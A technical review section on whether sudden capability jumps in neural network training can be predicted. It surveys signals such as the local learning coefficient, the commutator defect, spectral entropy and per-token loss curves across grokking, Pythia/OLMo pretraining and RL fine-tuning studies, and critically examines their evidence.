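The clearest precursor in the language model came from a composition score computed from the weights alone, rather than from the LLC. During the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to compose, meaning that second-layer heads started to read from the part of the internal signal that first-layer heads write to. Hoogland and colleagues detected this before any measurable change in the circuit's attention patterns or the model's outputs. The induction heads formed only after step 8,500.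 However, the researchers identified these heads by their later role and did not test whether the composition score could have picked them out at the time.

The LLC does not always rise as a network learns. In the language model it fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the previous-token heads were forming, and in the regression network it fell from step 40,000 to step 320,000. A fall means the network has become simpler, in the sense that fewer of its weights matter. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the regression network's LLC fell partly because its normalisation weights collapsed, which stopped many other weights from affecting the output. The Bayesian example above describes only a rise. The formula also favours a lower LLC at the same loss, but nobody has fully explained these falls. A monitor that flagged only rises would miss the stage in which half of the induction circuit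 formed.

A plateau occurs at step 8,500, just before the induction heads form. Hoogland and colleagues found it by fitting a smooth curve to the finished run and looking for places where the slope was close to zero. Later checkpoints helped to locate it, so this doesn't show that it could have served as a warning during training. The result also depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how close to zero the slope has to be. A plateau doesn't indicate what will come next or when, and the four named stages of the language model varied in length, lasting 900, 5,600, 2,000 and 8,500 steps.

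The local learning coefficient (LLC) detected changes that cruder measures missed. In the regression network, curvature-based statistics showed only one of the four stage boundaries. The loss curve clearly showed two, so the LLC's advantage over the loss curve was about two boundaries.

### Later work on the LLC

A single LLC estimate for a whole network can reveal only large changes. Barez and colleagues describe a refinement that estimates the LLC for the weights of one attention head at a time, or for one kind of text. In a two-layer transformer, heads that did the same job ended up with similar values, which had changed in similar ways during training. Heads with high values tended to memorise common word combinations, and heads with low values followed simple rules such as induction or matching brackets. Researchers also used the method to find a circuit that nobody had described before.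 The method works without prior knowledge of what a head does, but it takes a lot of compute, and researchers have tried it only on very small models.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, applied the Bayesian trade-off to a general skill that appears and then fades. They trained transformers of 2.65 million weights on the regression task, but drew the hidden rules from a fixed set of between 1 and 32,768. A network can solve this task with ridge regression, a standard formula that works for any linear rule, or it can memorise the set and judge which rules fit the examples in the context. Memorising is more accurate on the training distribution but less accurate on rules from outside the set.

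With an intermediate number of rules, the networks moved first towards ridge regression and then towards the memorised set, so their error on new rules fell and later rose again. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a changing balance between loss and complexity, in which the simpler general solution comes first and a more accurate, more complex one replaces it, as in the worked example. Their LLC estimates for the competing solutions support this account. A later transition may therefore affect a skill that testing found at an earlier checkpoint.

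Barez and colleagues judge that most evidence of early warning is retrospective, including the evidence for the LLC. They note that researchers have matched changes in the LLC to known events only after training and have not yet used it to predict a transition. So far, researchers have mainly used it to detect changes during a run that they had no specific test for.

### Oscillations in the early loss

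Researchers have proposed signals meant to predict grokking well before the network generalises. The one that requires the least computation uses only the training loss. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) noticed that the loss curves of networks that later grokked tended to oscillate. They trained two-layer transformers on modular arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they removed the slow trend from the loss over the first 400 steps and measured the energy of the remaining oscillations.

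On modular addition, with half of the table used for training, a map of this energy across the combinations resembled a map of the networks' accuracy on held-out problems at step 10,000. In one run, the network memorised the training data within 300 steps and generalised after about 7,000. A 400-step test could therefore save most of the computation spent searching for a combination that works.

The main evidence is that the two maps look alike, which does not establish a fixed warning threshold or a known error rate. The method also addresses only whether a network will generalise, not when. Networks that had not generalised by step 10,000 were counted as failures, though some may have been slow. Notsawo and colleagues add that large learning rates can increase the oscillations without leading to grokking.

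Their networks trained on all the training examples at every step, so the oscillations could not come from the random choice of examples. A language model trains on different text in every batch, which by itself makes its loss fluctuate, so the signal would be much harder to find.

### The commutator defect

If a network trains on batch A and then on batch B, it ends up with slightly different weights than if it had trained on B and then on A. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) turns this difference into a warning signal called the commutator defect. The defect is the distance between the two end points reached from the current weights, divided by the product of the lengths of the two separate updates. If the gradient is the same everywhere nearby, the order makes no difference and the defect is zero.

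A network with one weight shows what the number responds to. Let the loss on batch A be ½(*w* − *s*)² and the loss on batch B be ½(*w* + *s*)², so that the batches pull the weight towards *s* and −*s*. Start at *w* = 0 with a learning rate of η. Updating on A and then B leaves the weight at −η²*s*, and the reverse order leaves it at η²*s*. The distance is 2η²*s*, each separate update has length η*s*, and the defect is 2/*s*. The curvature is 1 throughout, but the defect goes from 2 to 20 when *s* shrinks from 1 to 0.1. A rise can therefore come from shrinking gradients as well as from a more curved landscape. (Shrinking gradients are unlikely to explain all of Xu's results, because the defect was much lower in runs without weight decay, whose gradients should also have shrunk after memorisation.)

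The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its level at the start of training. Xu tested the alarm on six arithmetic operations modulo 97, with three seeds each. The networks learned four of the operations, after roughly 1,900 to 3,400 steps. In all 12 of those runs, the alarm went off 600 to 1,600 steps before accuracy on held-back problems reached 90%.

Networks never exceeded 78% accuracy on the other two operations, *a*² + *ab* + *b*² and *a*³ + *ab*. Their defect still rose to between 30 and 50 times its early level, well past the tenfold rise that triggers the alarm. In the successful runs it eventually rose more than 500-fold, so the two groups are easy to tell apart afterwards. Their curves overlap early in training, though, and Xu concludes that a rising defect is necessary for grokking but does not guarantee it.

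### Testing the lead times

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) extended the method to two other tasks. In SCAN, a network of about 1.5 million weights was trained on 2,048 examples to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a network of about 150,000 weights was trained on only 50 strings of brackets to give the depth of nesting at each position. Xu varied the learning rate over a wide range and counted a network as having grokked when its test accuracy stayed at 98% or more for three evaluations in a row.

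On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and the alarm came before grokking in 11 of them. The other one grokked at step 2,500 without an alarm. On the Dyck task, 15 of 16 runs grokked, all after an alarm. In several runs, the time between the alarm and grokking was more than 90% of the total time to grokking.

Such a long lead means that the alarm went off near the start of training. In all five SCAN runs, it went off between steps 700 and 3,000, although the networks took anywhere from 1,700 to 115,000 steps to grok. The alarm step therefore gave little indication of when a network would grok.

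| Learning rate | Alarm | Grokking | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | Step 1,000 | Step 1,800 | 800 |
| 0.0001 | Step 1,000 | Step 7,200 | 6,200 |
| 0.00005 | Step 1,000 | Step 14,500 | 13,500 |
| 0.0005 | Step 1,500 | Step 4,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.0005 | Step 1,500 | Step 16,000 | 14,500 |

The last two runs differ only in their seed. Their alarms came at the same step, but one network took four times as long as the other.

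Xu fitted a formula to the 11 SCAN runs with an alarm:

lead = 0.149 × *t*^1.18,

where *t* is the step at which the network grokked. The fit looks excellent. Its R², the share of the variation that it accounts for, is 0.990. Because the exponent is greater than 1, Xu concludes that the warning window grows faster than the training time, which would make the signal most useful in slow runs.

The formula cannot hold for long runs. Beyond about 39,000 steps, it gives a lead time longer than the run itself, which would put the warning before the start of training. For Xu's slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps.

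The good fit is also less informative than it looks. The lead is *t* minus the alarm step, so *t* appears on both sides of the equation. If the alarm always comes early, the lead is nearly equal to *t*, and the two are bound to correlate. An alarm that went off at step 1,000 in every run, whatever the network was doing, would give an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985 on the same 11 runs. Any alarm at a fixed step gives an exponent above 1, because that step is a smaller share of a longer run.

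To predict grokking, a forecaster would have to use the formula in reverse, starting from the alarm. An alarm at step 1,500 could mean grokking at either about step 4,750 or about step 29,000. The formula has no solution for alarms later than about step 2,400, but the alarm in the slowest run came at step 3,000.

The lead also depends heavily on what counts as the event. In a separate analysis, Xu dated the event to the first step at which accuracy reached 95%, without requiring it to stay there. For the three Dyck seeds at a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm came at step 200 under both definitions, but the average lead fell from about 4,700 steps to 800. For the three SCAN seeds at a learning rate of 0.0001, the average lead fell from about 5,800 steps to 2,000.

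Xu reports no false positives on these two tasks, based on six control runs without weight decay. None of the six grokked, but that does not show whether the warning signal appeared in any of them.

### Interfering with the landscape

Xu also tested whether the defect helps cause grokking. Over a whole run, the weights move mostly along a few directions. One intervention removed the part of each update outside those directions, and others pushed the weights in ways meant to increase the defect.

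| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 3,200 steps | 9,500–17,500 steps | 2,900 steps |
| Mild noise that raises the defect | No effect | 8,500 steps | About 40% faster |
| Large push that raises the defect | No effect | Did not grok | 1,500 steps |
| Updates confined to the main directions | Did not grok | 28,500 steps | 4,500 steps |

Confining the updates to the main directions delayed or prevented grokking on every task, so movement outside them seems to matter. The complete failure to grok in modular arithmetic is weaker evidence of this, because confining the updates to 16 random directions also prevented grokking. Partial suppression is better evidence, since removing three-quarters of the outside movement delayed grokking by 20–25%, while the same treatment with random directions changed the timing by less than 50 steps.

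Raising the defect had no consistent effect. In modular arithmetic, all 27 runs grokked at about the usual time, while on the Dyck task learning sped up. On SCAN, grokking with mild noise came only slightly earlier than in the fastest ordinary run, and a large push prevented it within the training budget. The defect seems to be a symptom of changes that the network needs, so it can serve as a warning signal, but this gives no reason to expect it to control when learning happens.

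### Signals based on dimension

A network that has found a compact solution may use fewer independent directions, either in its weights or in its internal signals. Xu tested several measures of this kind on the weights, and their timing varied between tasks. On the Dyck task, the share of the weights' movement that lies along a single direction peaked at step 600 and then declined, well before the network grokked at step 2,900. This measure behaved similarly in modular arithmetic, but on SCAN it was still rising when the network grokked. Another measure, the gap between the two largest singular values of an attention matrix, widened before grokking in modular arithmetic and after it on the other two tasks. On a new task, a developer would not know whether either signal would come before or after grokking.

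Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, studied internal activations instead. They fed 512 fixed examples to a one-layer transformer and recorded the 128 activations just before the output layer for each example. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the variation in these activations across examples is spread over 128 independent directions. It is 1 if every direction has an equal share and 0 if all the variation lies along one.

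On addition modulo 97, with 20% of the table as training data, the entropy started at about 0.78 and had fallen to an average of 0.609 by the time the network generalised, around step 14,360. That corresponds to a drop from about 44 effective directions to about 19. Entropy fell because the internal signals lined up more and more closely with the waves of the rotation algorithm. Across five seeds, the correlation between entropy and this alignment averaged −0.82. Entropy therefore tracks the same process as Nanda and colleagues' progress measures, but computing it does not require knowing about the waves.

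Truong and colleagues present an entropy of 0.609 as a critical threshold, but this is the average entropy at the grokking step over ten seeds, so an alarm set at that level would on average go off during the transition itself. In one run the entropy was still 0.654 when the network generalised, so the alarm would have come too late. Their reported lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, triggered by an entropy drop of more than 0.05 over a short window. On a permutation task that networks learned in about 4,400 steps, this rule gave a warning in only five of ten runs. The entropy at grokking was also higher on that task, at 0.655, so each task's threshold has to come from finished runs on that task.

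They also fitted a formula for the number of steps remaining:

steps remaining = 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65.

At an entropy of 0.70, the formula gives about 4,700 steps, but the 95% range for a single run extends about 6,000 steps either way. The formula explains roughly half of the variation, compared with 7% for the best formula based on the weight norm.

To test the formula on new data, they fitted it to nine seeds and predicted the tenth, with an average error of 3.2% of the grokking time. However, they measured that error at the last step before grokking. Because they took measurements every 200 steps, always predicting immediate grokking would have been off by about 200 steps there, or 1.4% of the average grokking time. They also report an advance warning of about 12,000 steps, counted from when the error first fell below 20%. A forecaster could not identify that point during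 the run, because the error is unknown until the network has generalised.

The interventions are more convincing than the forecasts. Truong and colleagues blended 10% of another example's signal into each example's before computing the loss, which kept the entropy from collapsing. Grokking then took 19,420 steps on average. To check whether a change in the weight norm caused the delay, they repeated the experiment while rescaling the weights to follow the norm of an ordinary run. Grokking took even longer, at 22,664 steps, and two of 30 networks did not generalise within 50,000 steps. The norm therefore does not explain the delay. But besides spreading out the signals, the blending makes every training example harder to answer, which could slow learning by itself.

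Entropy collapse can be a false warning. As a further control, Truong and colleagues trained networks made only of ordinary neuron layers, with no attention, on the same kind of task. The entropy collapsed in these networks too, but they never generalised, and their internal signals showed almost no alignment with the waves.

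## Language models observed during pretraining

Researchers designed most of the networks described so far to show one transition clearly. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text, the model learns thousands of things at once. Outsiders can rarely observe this stage as it happens, but if the developer publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, they can give each one the same tests and plot the scores against training time.

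Most of these studies use two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion weights, for 143,000 steps each. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) develops OLMo and saves a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026).

Pythia's 154 public checkpoints were saved at step 0, at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Only the one at step 2,000 falls in the window where Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. OLMo-2 7B's checkpoints are about twice as far apart in tokens. Testing every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use fewer. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which eight models acquire skills, using about one checkpoint for every 20 billion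 tokens. In Pythia that is a gap of about 9,500 steps, which would hide any jump in the first few thousand steps.

### The first few thousand steps

An untrained model gives every word about the same probability. It can improve quickly by learning which words are common, and then which words tend to follow which. An *n*-gram model uses only these statistics, estimating the chance of a word by counting how often it followed the previous *n* − 1 words in the training text. A 1-gram model uses the word's overall frequency, and a 5-gram model uses the four words before it.

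Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied language models at 1,418 checkpoints. They used Pythia models of all sizes, replicas of GPT-2, and 18 small models that they trained themselves, six each of the transformer, Mamba and RWKV designs. At every checkpoint they recorded the probability that the model gave to tens of thousands of words in sentences from outside its training data. They then fitted those probabilities using each word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how close its meaning was to the words before it.

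All the models went through the same phases. The influence of word frequency first rose sharply, then fell while the influence of 5-gram probability rose, and finally both levelled off. The three predictors together explained 86% to 98% of the variance when word frequency had the most influence. After that the fit dropped quickly, although the predictors still explained more than half of the variance even in the largest models. The headline figure of 98% therefore describes models early in training. The fit fell furthest in the largest Pythia models, which began to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks in the same phase, so these statistics probably miss most of the skills that interest a forecaster.

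From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 small models correlated at 0.93 or more with one another, even across designs. A small model could therefore be used to predict which kind of statistic a larger one will learn next. The timing would be harder to predict this way, because the phases came earlier in larger Pythia models but later in the larger of the two GPT-2 replicas.

Internal structure also changes fastest early on. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked features, which are directions in a model's internal signals that correspond to recognisable patterns, such as plural nouns. They used a crosscoder, which describes the signals of many checkpoints with one shared list of features and gives each feature a separate strength at each checkpoint. That strength is near zero until the feature forms.

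They applied this to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Some features were present in the random starting weights and slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, though this timing is approximate because the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000. The directions that represented features before and after that point were nearly unrelated. By step 1,000, the models had almost finished learning the frequencies of single words and word pairs. Some features appeared abruptly and others gradually.

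*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that in two small Pythia models, features appeared, died and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Because that early period is so short, the other 99% of the run would still contain about 70% of all the changes at those rates.

At least one skill appears at about the same point in training in Pythia models of different sizes. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes an experiment on when these models begin to separate the meanings of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". All of them started to do so fairly sharply near step 1,000. Small models then levelled off, but larger ones went on improving long afterwards. In the smallest model, certain attention heads began to attend to the clarifying word ("marinated") at the same time as the skill appeared, so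 tracking those heads would have confirmed the change without giving advance warning.

### A drop that shows in the loss

BERT is an older language model that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence instead of predicting the next word. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT with three random seeds in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), and in every run the loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000.

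Some heads in BERT attend mainly to words with a grammatical link to the current one, such as a verb's object. To measure this syntactic attention, Chen and colleagues predicted from the attention weights which word each word depends on, and compared the predictions with a standard grammatical analysis. They measured the model's command of grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs with one acceptable sentence in each pair. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of the drop in loss. The BLiMP score began to rise sharply in the second part of the drop, after syntactic attention had levelled off.

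They then tested whether the first change was necessary for the second by penalising attention to grammatical neighbours. When the penalty lasted throughout training, the jump in grammar never occurred. The penalty also made the overall loss worse in the long run, so some of the harm may not have been specific to grammar. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps gave a somewhat better model than applying none, although the advantage faded with longer training. Keeping it on past about step 6,000 damaged the model and blocked syntactic attention long after the penalty had ended.

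Syntactic attention is therefore a real precursor, in a model trained on ordinary text. As a warning signal it is less impressive, because the structure and the skill both appeared within the same 10,000 steps. Chen and colleagues also dated both changes after the run had finished. They took the onset of a change in a curve *f* to be the step *t* with the largest value of

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)],

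which is the sharpest upward bend. With Δ set to 5,000 steps, the formula needs a measurement from 5,000 steps after the bend, and the bend counts as the onset only if no later one is sharper.

### Changes later in the run

Pythia models keep changing after the first few thousand steps, but fewer of the changes match a known skill. In the model with 6.9 billion weights, Ge and colleagues found that features for the previous token formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features for induction and for the wider context formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction heads form much earlier, so the later induction features may be particular uses of the copying mechanism. Among 100 features that a language model rated for complexity, the more complex ones tended to peak later, but the ratings explained only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

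Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, looked for later transitions with a measure that needs no list of features. They fed 15,000 passages to checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia, took the final layer's signal at the last token of each passage, and measured how many independent directions those signals occupied. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the variation along direction *i*, the effective number of directions is

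exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

Ten directions with equal shares of the variation give 10. If one direction has 90% and the other nine split the rest equally, the result is about 1.7.

The loss fell almost steadily throughout, while the number of directions collapsed as the learning rate warmed up, grew two- or threefold, and then shrank again. During the growth, the models' predictions increasingly resembled *n*-gram counts, and the resemblance peaked near the end of that phase. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved steadily during both the growth and the later shrinkage. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options, rose suddenly at about the time the resemblance to *n*-grams stopped growing.

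This is the best example in these studies of a sudden gain after the earliest part of training, but there are two reasons for caution. Li, Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference between the two benchmarks to TriviaQA's need for longer context, though some of it could come from the scoring, since an answer the model must write out in full is more exposed to the all-or-nothing effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described. The change in geometry may also be weak evidence about any particular skill, since the same three phases appear in a simple linear model that is trained on categories of unequal frequency and learns nothing resembling factual recall.

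Another approach uses only the text a model produces and needs no benchmark. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) applied a method from physics. For each point in training, they took a few checkpoints on either side and had them continue the same prompts. They computed how well an ideal judge could tell from a continuation whether it came from before or after that point. The score is 0 if the judge can only guess and 1 if the judge is always right, and a peak in the score marks a rapid change in behaviour.

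With six checkpoints on each side, a Pythia model's scores had a large peak at the start of training and another near step 80,000. With one checkpoint on each side, the scores for short prompts peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Each of these peaks came from a single odd checkpoint, after which the model returned almost to its earlier behaviour. Using six checkpoints on each side averages out such checkpoints, but during a live run it would delay detection by almost 6,000 steps, or about 12 billion tokens.

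The method detects a change but doesn't identify what changed. One weight matrix also changed quickly near step 80,000, and Arnold and colleagues suggest only that the two events may be related. *Basic facts about language models during training*, a study by the AI company Conjecture, describes a fairly sudden shift in the distribution of Pythia's attention weights near step 20,000 at every model size examined. Neither study links its shift to a skill, so a developer alerted by these signals would not know from them what to test for.

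### Many small jumps under a smooth loss

The overall loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns each pattern suddenly. Suppose a model has 1,000 patterns to learn, each affecting an equal share of the tokens, and learning a pattern immediately cuts the loss on its tokens from 4 nats to 1. If the model learns patterns at an even rate across the seven doublings from step 1,000 to step 128,000, the average loss falls by about 0.43 nats with each doubling. The total decline consists of 1,000 drops of 0.003 nats, each too small to see on a plot.

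Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested this idea on more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion weights. They tracked the loss on individual tokens of a fixed validation text and fitted each token's curve with

loss at step *t* ≈ final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(*t* − τ))],

where σ is an S-shaped function that goes from 0 to 1. The size of the drop is Δ, its steepness is λ, and τ is the step at its middle, which they call the token's learning time. Typically the loss on a token stayed on a high plateau, dropped within a limited stretch of training and then settled on a lower plateau. Many tokens had early learning times and progressively fewer had late ones. When Wang, Yang and colleagues placed one average drop at each learning time and added them all up, the result closely matched the slope of the overall loss curve.

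In three runs with different seeds, the loss on the same tokens dropped at similar times, so one completed run could help predict roughly when a repeat of it will learn each token. Using these learning times to give more weight to text whose tokens were due to be learned made the validation loss fall 11% faster.

The fits are weaker evidence that learning is abrupt. An S-curve can describe a gradual decline (low λ) as well as a jump (high λ), and Wang, Yang and colleagues fitted the curves only after training. The loss on one token also doesn't measure a single skill, because predicting a word may require grammar, factual knowledge and copying, each learned at a different time.

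Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate such mixtures. They split each change in a token's loss into parts due to the weights' movement along different directions, then grouped tokens whose parts changed together. They tested this on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers, where some digits of the answer depend on a carry from the column to the right. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered the digit positions but not carrying. Only 51% of the tokens in the group with the most carries involved one, compared with 97% in a group found by direction. About a third of the groups found by direction changed suddenly after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss was already flat, whereas none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

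In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, the same method found sudden changes for particular constructions, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The ordinary loss on those tokens fell smoothly, so the jump along one direction was either small or offset by movement along others. Such a jump does not necessarily change what the model can do. The method is also biased towards finding drops, because it discards directions along which the average loss rises, and then discards tokens whose loss rises along a remaining direction. The second step removed about half of the tokens for a typical direction in both experiments. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the addition model every 20 steps, which they expect to be too resource-intensive for large models.

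### Grokking without a test set

If a language model learns different parts of its data at different times, it might grok some while others lag behind. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, reported this in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. They used ten evenly spaced checkpoints and four kinds of text with matching benchmarks: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry.

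OLMoE trained on most texts only about once, so Li, Fan and Zhou needed their own test of memorisation. They counted a text as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its loss was below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value from then on. They set the threshold so that 20–25% of the texts counted as memorised before the last checkpoint. To test the model on benchmark questions, they first fine-tuned each checkpoint lightly so that it would follow instructions. They counted a question as learned from the checkpoint after which the model answered it correctly with at most one wrong answer. They then grouped texts by when they were memorised and questions by when they were learned, and paired each group of texts with the group of questions closest to it in meaning.

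In the plotted pairs of mathematics groups, the loss on the texts levelled off some time before accuracy on the questions jumped. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later. Across whole benchmarks, performance on mathematics and code began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised many more texts than common sense and chemistry required.

The leaps in the paired groups are close to inevitable, because Li, Fan and Zhou sorted the questions by when the leap occurred. If a model's accuracy rose in a straight line from 0% to 90% over ten checkpoints, and the model never forgot an answer, sorting its questions by the checkpoint at which they became correct would give nine groups, each jumping from 0% to 100%. The same would happen if the model's confidence in every answer grew smoothly and each answer became correct when confidence in it passed some threshold.

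The word "memorised" is also misleading. A text can reach a low loss before the model has trained on it, as Li, Fan and Zhou acknowledge, and a low loss on unseen text is a form of generalisation. Their results show that different kinds of text become easy to predict at different times, and that benchmark scores keep rising after the loss on the earliest texts has flattened. They are much weaker evidence of the long wait and sudden change seen in small networks trained on arithmetic.

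Li, Fan and Zhou also propose a way to track generalisation without a test set. They studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. They recorded the main experts that each text used in every layer, and measured the distance between two texts as the number of insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one text's list into the other's. If two lists differ only because one text used expert 9 where the other used expert 5, the distance is 1.

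This distance fell after the texts had reached a low loss, meaning that the model handled similar texts in increasingly similar ways. The distance between mathematics and code did not fall steadily, so the model was not simply drifting towards using the same experts for everything. Across the four domains, the distance's correlation with benchmark accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98. The correlation for training loss ranged from about zero to +0.79, whereas a useful loss measure would correlate negatively with accuracy.

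These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Li, Fan and Zhou calculated them from fewer than ten checkpoints in a single run, all taken after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Two quantities that each drift steadily in one direction will correlate strongly over so few points, even if they are unrelated. Because they left out the earlier checkpoints, they also did not test whether the distance gives any warning before accuracy begins to rise.

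The measure is not ready for use during a live run either. It applies to texts the model has memorised, which are identified by comparing each text's loss with its value at the last checkpoint, and nobody knows that value until training ends. A developer could substitute a rule based on recent checkpoints, but Li, Fan and Zhou did not test one. They do propose constructing an equivalent for ordinary transformers, which have no routes to compare.

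### How early the clear jumps come

The dated changes in these studies fall at very different points of the run.

| Change | When it happened | Share of the run | Linked to a skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Pythia features begin to form | About step 1,000 of 143,000 | 0.7% | Partly |
| Pythia separates word meanings | About step 1,000 | 0.7% | Yes |
| BERT learns grammar | Steps 20,000–30,000 of a planned 1 million | 2–3% | Yes |
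| Pythia's attention weights shift | About step 20,000 | 14% | No |
| Pythia's output distribution shifts | About step 80,000 | 56% | No |

Except for the sudden rise on TriviaQA, the jumps clearly linked to a skill come in the first few per cent of training, as does the formation of induction heads. Other later gains, such as the steady rise on SciQ and the continued improvement of large models at separating word meanings, look mostly gradual.

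Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Suppose a model learns a skill over one doubling of its training steps. The gain looks abrupt if it happens between steps 1,000 and 2,000, which is 0.7% of Pythia's run, and gradual if it happens between steps 64,000 and 128,000, which is 45%. Individual tokens do not seem to follow this rule, since Wang, Yang and colleagues found that drops in their loss had similar shapes whether they came early or late. But a broad skill depends on many tokens learned at different times, so it can improve slowly even if the loss on each token drops quickly.

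Researchers also have few repeated runs for judging how much a jump's timing varies. Pythia has nine extra seeds for its models of up to 410 million weights, but only one run for each larger model. Arnold and colleagues found that a single strange checkpoint can resemble a transition. Michaelov and colleagues traced a large spread between GPT-2 replicas late in training to one checkpoint of one seed. The order of events may be more dependable than their timing, because *Logic Before Language* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that models acquire skills in a broadly consistent way across seeds, model families and mixtures of training data.

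The largest model in any of these studies has 13 billion weights, far fewer than today's frontier models. The skills that clearly emerge at a particular point in training are mostly simple ones, such as grammar and choosing between word meanings. Harder skills, which small models never acquire, could still appear suddenly, late in a much larger training run.

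## Sudden changes in reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Developers almost always fine-tune a pretrained model before releasing it. They train it on chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions, and the weights change by the same procedure as in pretraining. Then they usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The runs in the studies below last about 40 to 1,800 steps, far fewer than pretraining, but in some of them the model goes from almost never showing a skill to showing it nearly every time.

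### Learning from rare successes

In mathematics and programming, the reward is usually 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the average for that problem. When every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem.

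Suppose a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and each training step uses 1,000 attempts. The chance that a step contains at least one success is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Roughly nine steps in ten therefore have no effect, and the first success takes ten or eleven steps on average. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, the first success takes about 1,000 steps on average.

Each success then makes further successes more likely. In a simple model of this, a single number θ sets the success rate *p* through *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The average update to θ is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), and *p* responds to a change in θ in the same proportion, which gives

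d*p*/d*t* = *p*²(1 − *p*)².

While *p* is small, it grows in the same way as the weights in the product of three.

| Starting success rate | Time to reach 50% | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 108 | 27 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,013 | 27 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,017 | 27 |

The climb takes equally long in every row, so the jump looks more sudden when the first successes are rarer. A developer could measure the growth during the wait, but only with a very large test, because at a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 attempts usually produces no successes. In real training, the timing of the first few successes also depends on chance, and until they arrive, the time already spent waiting doesn't affect how much longer the wait is expected to last.

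### Jumps after a long plateau

An average over many problems can hide jumps on individual ones, as the overall loss does in pretraining. Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, found such jumps in a toy system with no neural network, only a graph of 800 points with 40 links leading out of each. Training adjusts the probability of following each link. Each problem has a starting point and an answer point, and a random walk earns a reward if it reaches the answer within 20 steps. When 128 problems shared the same links, the average success rate rose quickly and then slowly, but the late-learned problems plotted in the paper each improved in a sharp S-curve. The variance in the length of the walks peaked during each jump, when old and new routes briefly coexisted, so it could be used to confirm a jump but not to predict one.

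Hu and colleagues have weaker evidence from a real language model than from their toy model. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on a sample of these rose from 44% to 50% in the first 100 steps and took another 1,700 to get close to 60%. The model learned some individual problems and then forgot them, instead of improving in a clean jump. A sharp S-curve did appear when they trained the model on a single problem, as in *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (2025). The idea that the slow average in ordinary training is a sum of such jumps remains an inference from the toy model.

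A rise in average accuracy can also hide losses. On Minerva, a separate set of test problems, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.8% at step 200 to 28.8% at step 1,800, while the chance of at least one right answer in 128 attempts fell from about 70% to 64%.

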